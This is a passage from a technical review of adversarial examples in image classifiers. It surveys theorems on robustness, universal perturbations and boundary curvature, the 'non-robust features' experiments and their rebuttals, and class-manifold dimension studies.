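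Deep networks have too few training images for the guarantee to apply. Their VC dimension is at least of the order of their number of weights. Some of the leading robust CIFAR-10 classifiers have more than 200 million weights, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether voting among adversarially trained networks would improve their robustness on new images.

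### Computing time

Voting also requires more computation, because Montasser's method trains a number of classifiers proportional to the dual VC dimension. This dimension measures how many classifiers in the family can disagree in every possible pattern. For linear classifiers it is about as large as V, but for some families it reaches 2^(V+1) − 1, or 2,047 when V is 10. Montasser proved that for such families any method that trains fewer classifiers can fail, with a robust error above 20% in at least a third of attempts, even with unlimited data. In ordinary learning, three classifiers are enough. Each training run must also solve its problem exactly, whereas adversarial training of a deep network only approximates the solution.

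*Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) studied computing time directly, for Gaussian inputs and the l2 norm. It considered all classifiers for which an input lies within r of the boundary with probability at most Kr, for every r. A standard method, fitting a polynomial to the labels, competes with the best of these classifiers in accuracy, but its boundary can pass close to a large share of the inputs.

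Their method adds one coordinate, a, to the polynomial Q. It stands for the distance that an attacker may move the input x, and the training enforces, approximately, the condition

$$\|\nabla_x Q(x,a)\|_2 \le \frac{\partial Q(x,a)}{\partial a}.$$

If moving the input never changes Q faster than increasing a does, then every value that Q(·, 0) takes within r of x lies between Q(x, −r) and Q(x, r). Keeping these two bounds close together makes the classifier robust without a search for the worst perturbation, which would be intractable for such polynomials.

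The resulting classifier has an error rate within t of the best in the family, and the probability that an input lies within r of its boundary is still at most a constant times Kr. When Kr is no larger than about t, the running time is roughly d to the power K²/t², apart from logarithmic factors in the exponent. This nearly matches a lower bound on the time that a broad type of algorithm needs for accuracy alone, so under Gaussian data, robustness does not require much more computation than accuracy. Neither task is practical, however. With K = 1, t = 0.1 and the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the formula gives about 10³⁴⁹ steps.

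### More parameters

Bubeck and Sellke proved in 2021 that fitting noisy labels smoothly takes many more parameters than fitting them at all. Let N be the number of training examples and P the number of parameters. A function that fits the examples more closely than the noise in the labels warrants must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about

$$\sqrt{\frac{Nd}{P}},$$

up to constants and logarithmic factors. The theorem assumes that the inputs display concentration of measure, as points on a sphere do, and that the parameters are bounded and change the function in a controlled way.

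This again follows from the geometry of such data, on which a function with Lipschitz constant L stays close to its average almost everywhere. The probability that the function is far from its average at a random input is about e^(−d/L²), so the probability that it matches N random label errors at once is about e^(−Nd/L²). A family with P parameters contains roughly e^P noticeably different functions, so one of them can match all N errors only if P is at least about Nd/L².

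For CIFAR-10, Nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or 154 million, while about 50,000 parameters can be enough just to fit the labels. The 154 million is only a guide, because the theorem does not fix the constants and real images vary in fewer directions than they have pixels. The theorem also does not imply that a smaller network must be fragile on most images, since a function can be steep in a few places and smooth elsewhere. But it makes a need for large networks plausible when robustness is the goal, which agrees with the measured scaling laws for adversarial training.

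### Loss of accuracy

Robust networks on RobustBench are several percentage points less accurate on clean images than ordinary ones. Tsipras and colleagues proved in 2018 that such a loss is unavoidable for some data. In their example, one input value equals the label y, which is 1 or −1, with a probability of, say, 95%. Another 10,000 values are each weakly correlated with the label, such as 0.03y plus noise with a standard deviation of 1.

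Averaging the faint values predicts the label with 99.87% accuracy. An attacker who can change every value by 0.06 can turn each 0.03y into −0.03y, so the faint values look exactly like those of the other class and the classifier fails almost every time. Using only the first value gives 95% accuracy with or without the attack, because a change of 0.06 cannot turn 1 into −1.

No classifier combines the advantages of both. After the attack, 95% of the images from class −1 have a first value of −1 and faint values typical of class 1. So do 5% of genuine images from class 1, and a very accurate classifier has to label those correctly. It therefore mislabels the attacked images that look the same, which are 19 times as common. A classifier with an ordinary error rate of δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ, which is 2.6% at the averaging classifier's error rate.

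The attack in this example reverses most of the evidence about the class, so even an ideal observer who saw only the altered image would answer differently. The theorem shows that accuracy and robustness can conflict, but whether they do for photographs depends on whether small perturbations can erase such evidence.

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, found a much smaller loss when the classifier can take any form and the perturbations are small. (They describe the result of Tsipras and colleagues as one about linear classifiers, but the argument above works for all classifiers.) They compared the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible ordinary risk, with a classifier that minimises the risk under perturbations of size e. Within any bounded region, the two decision regions differ by a distance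 of at most

$$C\sqrt{e}\ \text{ if the Bayes boundary may have corners,}\qquad C\,e\ \text{ if it is smooth.}$$

An earlier bound by two of the three researchers was of order e^(1/(d+2)). At e = 0.01 and d = 3,072, this is 0.9985, which is no better than having no limit on the perturbation, whereas √e is 0.1 in any dimension.

The theorem applies to two classes whose densities vary continuously and differ by an amount that grows at least in proportion to the distance from the Bayes boundary. The constant C depends on these densities and on the dimension d, so the bound is informative only when e is small for the data in question. The bound measures how far the boundary moves, not how many extra errors result. With a finite sample, the proof requires on the order of e^(−cd) examples, with c between 1.5 and 3. For d = 10, e = 0.1 and c = 2, that is 10²⁰ examples.

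These conditions explain why the theorem does not contradict the example of Tsipras and colleagues, in which a budget of 0.06 is small for a single value but large compared with the evidence that value carries. Morris and colleagues fix the data and let the budget shrink. Their result qualifies the claim that robust classifiers must be inaccurate, and supports Nakkiran's earlier suggestion that the loss of accuracy often comes from classifiers that are too simple.

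Even the best possible classifier may have to give up some ordinary accuracy to become more robust. Suppose that inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that one of two classes occupies only an interval of width 0.02 in the middle. A classifier that labels every input correctly can still be fooled by perturbations of up to 0.05 on 12% of inputs, those in the interval or within 0.05 of it. A classifier that assigns every input to the other class has 2% ordinary error, but its robust error is also only 2%.

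Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, used many such intervals to find the smallest excess error that any method can guarantee, relative to the Bayes classifier without an attack. Let β describe how smoothly the probability of a class varies between inputs, and let α describe how rarely that probability is close to one half. When the smoothness is the same in every direction and αβ is below 1, the excess error for n examples and perturbations of size r is of the order of

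$$n^{-\beta(1+\alpha)/(2\beta+d)}+r^{\beta(1+\alpha)/(\beta+1)}.$$

The first term shrinks as data accumulate, but the second remains even if the learner knows the distribution exactly. For β = 1, α = 0.5 and r = 0.01, the second term is about 0.03, up to a constant. When αβ is above 1, it is only of order r. Zhang and colleagues also found ranges of r in which no method can have the best rate for both ordinary error and error under attack.

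Their theorem assumes that the inputs fill the whole space, which photographs do not. With 3,072 input values and the same α and β, a million examples would reduce the first term by less than 1%, yet networks learn CIFAR-10 from 50,000. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Javanmard and Mehrabi that low-dimensional structure in the data can ease the conflict, so that one classifier is nearly optimal for both kinds of error.

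## Experiments designed to test the explanations

Theorems that apply to all classifiers do not explain most of the fragility of real networks, because the upper limits they set on robustness are far above the robustness measured by attacking those networks. Other explanations concern what trained networks have learned or the shape of their decision boundaries, and some make predictions that experiments can contradict.

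### One perturbation for most images

If the decision boundary faced a different way near every image, a perturbation made for one photograph would do little to another. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single vector v that changes the label of most images:

$$\|v\|_p\le\xi,\qquad \mathbb{P}_{x\sim\mu}\big(f(x+v)\neq f(x)\big)\ge 1-\delta.$$

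Here ξ is the maximum size of v and δ is the share of images that may keep their label.

Their algorithm starts with v = 0 and goes through 10,000 training images one at a time. If an image keeps its label when v is added, DeepFool finds the shortest extra step that changes the label, and the algorithm adds this step to v. If v is now larger than the maximum size, the algorithm reduces it to that size. It goes through the images repeatedly until v changes enough labels.

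The table gives the share of labels that changed on 50,000 other ImageNet photographs. Perturbations were limited either to a change of 10 in each value on the 0 to 255 scale or to an l2 norm of 2,000, which is about 4% of the norm of an average photograph.

| Network | l-infinity, 10 | l2, 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 85.6% |
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 87.0% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 90.3% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 84.5% |
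| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 82.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 88.5% |

Higher rates are possible, since *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations* (2020) reports improvements of more than 15% on two VGG networks. *Fast Feature Fool* (2017) computed a perturbation from the network alone, without using any photographs, and it changed 56.44% of GoogLeNet's labels.

The results rule out the possibility that the decision boundary's orientation varies independently from image to image. If it did, a universal perturbation would need to be about as long as a random one to change most labels, which is about 20,000 by the square-root law for random noise. The universal perturbations were a tenth as long, about 2,000, and random noise of that length changed only 10% of the labels.

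Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then measured how much the orientations have in common. For many photographs, they computed the shortest label-changing perturbation, which is perpendicular to the boundary, and found that most lie close to a low-dimensional subspace. A random vector of length 2,000 from the 100 leading directions changed 38% of the labels on new photographs, well above 10% but well below the algorithm's 85%. They attributed the gap between 38% and 85% to the algorithm picking the best direction rather than a random one.

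### Boundaries that bend toward the images

A year later Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, found that shared orientation was not enough. They proved that if the boundary is flat near each image and all the shortest perturbations lie in a subspace of dimension m, some vector v of length

$$\frac{\sqrt{e\,m}}{\delta}$$

changes the label of a share 1 − δ of the images, either when added or when subtracted. The unit of length is the distance from an image to the boundary, which they took to be the same for all images.

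For a linear classifier with 1,000 classes, m is 999. At δ = 0.2 the guaranteed length is 261, not much less than the 388 that the square-root law gives for random noise on ImageNet inputs. Deep networks typically need a larger m, so the guarantee is even weaker for them. A flat boundary also has two sides, so if v pushes a cat toward the boundary between cats and dogs, it pushes a dog away from that boundary.

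A boundary that bends toward the image avoids both problems. Suppose that in some plane the boundary is a circle of radius 50, and the image is inside it, at a distance of 1 from the boundary. A sideways move, at right angles to the shortest route, reaches the circle after √(50² − 49²), or about 9.95, in either direction, whereas it would never reach a flat boundary. If the boundary bends this way in the same sideways direction for most images, adding one vector of length 10 changes most labels.

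The second theorem assumes a subspace of dimension m in which the boundary bends toward almost every image along most directions. Let κ measure the bending, so that a circle of radius R has κ = 1/(2R). A universal perturbation then exists with a length of at most

$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{m}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{\kappa}},$$

apart from a small loss for the directions that do not bend enough. In the example κ is 0.01, so the second term is 10. The first term allows for vectors that point slightly away from the boundary. With m = 100 and δ = 0.1 it is 24.5, for a total of about 34, compared with 55 for random noise on CIFAR-10 images.

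The proof finds v by drawing a random vector from the curved subspace, so random vectors from that subspace should also work in practice. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this prediction on LeNet with CIFAR-10. They averaged the boundary's second derivatives near 100 training images and kept the directions with the largest average curvature. Random vectors from this subspace changed nearly 85% of the labels on unseen images, although they were only a fifth as long as the random noise needed to change most labels. The 2016 algorithm did about as well but needed at least 2,000 images. Random vectors from the subspace of shortest perturbations could not reach such rates.

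This is good evidence, since the damaging directions came from the theory rather than from a search for a universal perturbation. But the 85% comes from one small network. For ImageNet, the evidence is a set of two-dimensional slices. In these, CaffeNet's boundary bends sharply toward the image along a universal perturbation and is nearly flat along random directions.

Shared curvature accounts for two further observations. First, universal perturbations transfer between networks to some extent. The one computed for VGG-19 changed at least 53% of the labels in each of the other five networks, though GoogLeNet's changed only 39 to 46%. In the 2017 experiments, networks with different architectures shared some curved directions. Second, training on universal perturbations gives little protection against new ones. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained VGG-F further on images with ten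 different universal perturbations, a newly computed one still changed 76.2% of the labels, down from 93.7%. After a second round of training, the rate was 80.0%. A subspace of curved directions contains many other perturbations, so a network can learn to resist ten and remain vulnerable to others.

Because the theorem measures length in multiples of the distance to the boundary, it cannot explain why that distance is so small.

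### Useful but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that networks are fragile because they learn patterns that really do predict the label but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. For two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, they define a feature as a function φ from images to numbers, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is useful if

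$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\,\varphi(x)\,]>0,$$

and robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst allowed perturbation of each image. A useful, non-robust feature meets only the first condition. The faint input values in the example of Tsipras and colleagues, who proved that accuracy and robustness can conflict, are features of this kind.

A small example shows why training favours such features. Suppose one input value averages 1 for the first class and −1 for the second, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Another averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the noise is Gaussian, either value alone gives 97.7% accuracy. The best classifier uses both and is 99.8% accurate. It weights each value by its mean divided by its variance, which gives weights of 4 and 40. But the average image of each class is only 0.2 from this classifier's boundary, because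 an attacker can cross it by mainly changing the heavily weighted value. Ignoring that value would increase the distance to 1.

Ilyas and colleagues analysed adversarial training for Gaussian classes like these. It leaves the learned means unchanged but replaces each variance σ² with a larger one,

$$\sigma_r^2=\frac{\sigma^2}{2}+\frac{1}{\lambda}+\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}+\frac{\sigma^4}{4}},$$

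where λ falls as the attacker's budget grows. If λ is 4, the weights in the example become 1.5 and 0.36. The average image is now 1.0 from the boundary, and accuracy is 98.0%. The classifier still uses the fragile value, but only a little.

### Training on images with the wrong labels

The main experiment tests whether the perturbations that fool a network contain real information about the classes. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and chose an incorrect target class for each training image. They used projected gradient descent to find a perturbation of each image, with an l2 norm of at most 0.5, that moved the network toward the target class. They then relabeled the image as the target class, so a barely altered image of a cat might be labeled "deer". They trained a new network from scratch on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

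The new network should do better than chance, which is 10%, if the perturbations contain patterns that real deer share, but it can learn nothing about real deer from perturbations that exploit accidents of the first network.

In one version, the target class was chosen at random, so it was occasionally the correct one. In the other, it was the next class in the list, so the target was deer for every cat and dog for every deer. The table also gives results for nine broad ImageNet classes, such as dogs and birds, with a perturbation budget of 3.

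| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Nine ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most convincing because, in that version, what a person sees in the picture always predicts the wrong label. A network that learned only the visible shapes would call every real cat a deer and score 0%. The 43.7% accuracy must therefore come from the perturbations, so they contain patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs.

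A second experiment tests whether the training images or the training method causes the fragility. Ilyas and colleagues took an adversarially trained network and tried to make training images that kept only the features it uses. For each original image, they started from a different, randomly chosen image and altered it until the network's last hidden layer responded almost as it did to the original. Ordinary training on the resulting images produced a network with 85.4% accuracy on unaltered test images and 21.9% under attack at an l2 budget of 0.5. Under the same attack, accuracy is 0% after ordinary training on either the original images or images made in the same way from a non-robust network. The result for the non-robust network rules out the procedure itself as the cause of the added robustness.

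Standard training can therefore produce some robustness if the data change. However, the network trained this way on the altered images had less than a third of the robust accuracy of the adversarially trained network, which was 70.9% accurate under the same attack.

The explanation also implies that perturbations should transfer between networks that learn the same fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the images labelled with the next class. Those that classified ordinary photographs more accurately were also fooled more often by perturbations made for ResNet-50.

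### Objections and replies

In August 2019, several researchers published responses, with replies from the original team. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, objected that a perturbation can add a faint trace of a robust feature. When target classes are random, visible shapes carry no information about the label, so even a faint trace helps predict it. Goh estimated that robust features could account for at least 23.5 points of an 88% accuracy. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that they had designed the next-class version for this reason. In that version, the visible shapes strongly indicate the wrong class, and a faint trace cannot outweigh them. The reply is convincing, but it means that the 43.7% from the next-class version is better evidence than the higher 63.3% from the random version.

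Eric Wallace suggested that the new network might be copying the old one through its labels (distillation). He found that networks can also learn from ordinary images that another model has labelled incorrectly. Engstrom and colleagues answered that the effect occurs between different architectures, so the new network cannot be copying weights. It can only copy features, and it would fail on real photographs if those features were not useful there.

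In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) raised the most important objection by constructing perturbations that fool one network but contain nothing useful for training another. He trained ten other ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and searched for perturbations that made the target network choose the wrong class while the other ten still chose the right one. With an l2 budget of 2.5, these succeeded on the target network 99.3% of the time but made a newly trained network choose the intended wrong class only 1.7% of the time. He then repeated the next-class experiment with both these perturbations and ordinary adversarial ones.

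| Perturbations | Transfer to a new network | Accuracy on true labels after training | Accuracy on next-class labels after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Non-transferring | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

When the perturbations did not transfer between networks, the new network learned to match the visible shapes to their wrong labels. Nakkiran concluded that networks have plain bugs as well as useful but fragile features, and that the usual attacks happen to find the features.

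He also built a task without any fragile features. The images are all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% have the wrong label. A simple linear classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel value, where black is −1 and white is 1. A ResNet-18 was robust after one pass through the data, but once it had been trained to fit 99.9% of its 10,000 labels, a change of 0.01 altered its answer on almost every test image. The fragility came from fitting the wrong labels, which forces the network's output to change steeply between similar images.

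Engstrom and colleagues accepted these results. They said they had claimed only that fixing bugs will not remove the adversarial examples that come from features, not that all adversarial examples do. They added that networks do not learn useful features from perturbations that do not transfer, as their account of transfer predicts. Their reply is fair, but it leaves open how much of an ordinary network's fragility would remain if the network used no fragile features.

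The definition of useful, non-robust features is also weak because, as Goh (2019) noted in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, a useful robust feature combined with a useless fragile signal can meet it. Nakkiran called the definition vacuous because every data distribution has such features. Engstrom and colleagues conceded that it allows Goh's mixtures, but pointed out that a network trained on them would fail the next-class experiment. An attack would reverse only the useless part, and the useful part would teach the wrong label. The experiment therefore supports a stronger claim than the definition expresses.

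People may partly see the fragile patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed the labels that computers gave to adversarial images. Their guesses were well above chance for most of the images.

### How many dimensions a class fills

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, look for the cause in the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class:

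$$\{x\in[0,1]^d : p(c\mid x)>0.9\},$$

where p(c | x) is the network's probability for class c. They call this set the class's perceptual manifold. If it extends in nearly every direction, they argue, it passes close to every image, and a small perturbation is enough to enter it.

To sample the set, they start from an image of uniform random noise and follow the gradient until the network's probability for the class exceeds 0.9. They then measure the dimension of the samples in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, …, λ_d along the samples' principal axes:

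$$\frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

Three equal variances give 3. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18, or 2, because one axis dominates.

The nearest-neighbour measure divides each sample's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to the nearest. On a surface of dimension k, this ratio exceeds s with probability s^(−k). The second neighbour is at least twice as far away as the nearest for a quarter of the samples when k is 2, but for only about one in a million when k is 20. The observed ratios therefore give an estimate of k, but the estimate is too low unless the number of samples grows exponentially with k.

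| | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Ordinary WideResNet | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Most robust networks | about 250 | about 150 |

The two numbers in the paper's main comparison, 3,060 dimensions against 20, come from different measures. The gap is even wider when both sides are measured by the participation ratio, which on ImageNet was about 20 for photographs and over 130,000 for an ordinary ResNet-50, out of a possible 150,528. CLIP's sets were similarly large, and a string of random letters gave the same result as "a photo of a bedroom".

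### The ellipsoid model

Salvatore and colleagues use a simple model to connect dimension with distance. The class is a solid ellipsoid with k dimensions, centred at a random point of the d-dimensional cube of possible images. Another random point differs from the centre by an amount with variance 1/6 along each axis. In the d − k directions in which the ellipsoid has no thickness, this difference counts in full. In the other k directions, only the part that sticks out beyond the ellipsoid counts. The average squared distance is therefore about

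$$\frac{d-k}{6}+\max\Big(0,\;\sqrt{k/6}-R\Big)^2,$$

where R is the root-mean-square radius.

For a CIFAR-10 input and k = 20, the squared distance is about 509, almost the same as the 512 between two random points. In their simulation with k = 3,072 and radii between 6 and 30, it fell to about 50. (The formula gives only about 11 there, because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere.)

The model reproduces the direction of the effect but not its size. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of 7.1, while changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an l2 length of 1.7. An ellipsoid that extends in every dimension can still be much too far for an adversarial perturbation to reach.

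### Does dimension cause fragility?

If the hypothesis is correct, more robust networks should have sets of lower dimension that lie farther from random images. Salvatore and colleagues found both trends across 18 CIFAR-10 networks. Individual samples for the fragile network look like noise, but for one of the most robust networks, samples from a few classes with a participation ratio of 80 to 140 were recognisable as horses, dogs and deer.

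The correlation does not establish that a lower dimension causes robustness, because most of these networks owe their robustness to adversarial training, which could lower the dimension and raise robust accuracy separately. Testing the causal claim would require lowering the dimension directly and measuring whether robustness increases. One of the 18 networks, with 43.21% robust accuracy, has a participation ratio of 3,016 for frogs, nearly as high as the ordinary network's average, so a network can be considerably robust even when the set fills almost every dimension.

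The sampling method is a more serious problem. Every search starts from random noise and stops as soon as it succeeds. For a fragile network this takes only a tiny change, so the samples are still almost pure noise. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063 for CIFAR-10 and 131,000 for ImageNet, which is almost exactly what Salvatore and colleagues report for ordinary networks with samples of that size. The measured dimension therefore depends heavily on how far the search moved from its starting point. That distance is a measure of robustness, so the method itself produces some correlation between dimension and robust accuracy.

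Starting from photographs would make this clear. A fragile network's samples would then be almost unchanged photographs, and their participation ratio would probably be close to 10, so the same set would appear to have about 10 dimensions or 3,060, depending on the starting point. Salvatore and colleagues measured distances from photographs and found them slightly shorter than distances from noise.

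Strictly speaking, the set of inputs above the threshold has the same dimension for every network. Each of these inputs is surrounded by a small ball of others that are also above the threshold, just as an adversarial example is surrounded by other adversarial examples. That ball has all 3,072 dimensions of the input space. The set of images that a person recognizes as a cat also has full dimension, since a photograph of a cat still looks like a cat after faint noise is added in any direction. Comparing everything a network accepts with a collection of photographs therefore exaggerates the difference between networks and people.

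The 0.9 threshold also affects networks unequally. Robust networks are typically 60 to 70% confident on test images they classify correctly, while ordinary networks are often more than 95% confident. Doubling all of a network's class scores would enlarge every set without changing the network's robustness.

### Where the explanations disagree

The three explanations are largely compatible. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that universal perturbations are patterns that networks use as non-robust features, and the directions of strong curvature could be the ones along which those features change. A network that stopped using fragile features would need larger changes to an input before it assigned a class with high confidence, so the searches of Salvatore and colleagues would travel farther and find a lower dimension. Salvatore and colleagues reject this reading because they argue that robust networks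 compress the whole set rather than just ignoring particular features. But ignoring thousands of fragile features might look just like compression. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers another explanation, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons.

The next-class experiment counts against a purely geometric account. If a class were close to every image only because it fills the space, we would not expect a new network to learn anything about real photographs from the perturbations. Nakkiran's results count against fragile features being the only cause, because his network was fragile even though his black and white images had no fragile features. Both geometric explanations are consistent with that result, but neither predicted it.

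None of these experiments distinguishes the shared-curvature explanation from the non-robust-features explanation. Moosavi Dezfooli's later finding that training for lower curvature makes networks more robust fits both, since a flatter network may also rely less on fragile features. A more direct test could use universal perturbations, which push most images into a few dominant classes on GoogLeNet. One could add such a perturbation to photographs of other things, label them all with the dominant class, repeat this with perturbations for other classes, and train a new network on all the resulting images. If universal perturbations are features, the network should recognise real photographs of those classes, which the curvature theory gives no reason to expect.

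Another test would measure the boundaries and class sets of networks trained in the ordinary way on the images that Ilyas and colleagues made from a robust network. These networks are partly robust, although their training did not penalise curvature or dimension. If their boundaries were also flatter and their class sets smaller, the geometry would be a consequence of the features in the data. If the geometry were unchanged, neither curvature nor dimension could explain the gain in robustness.
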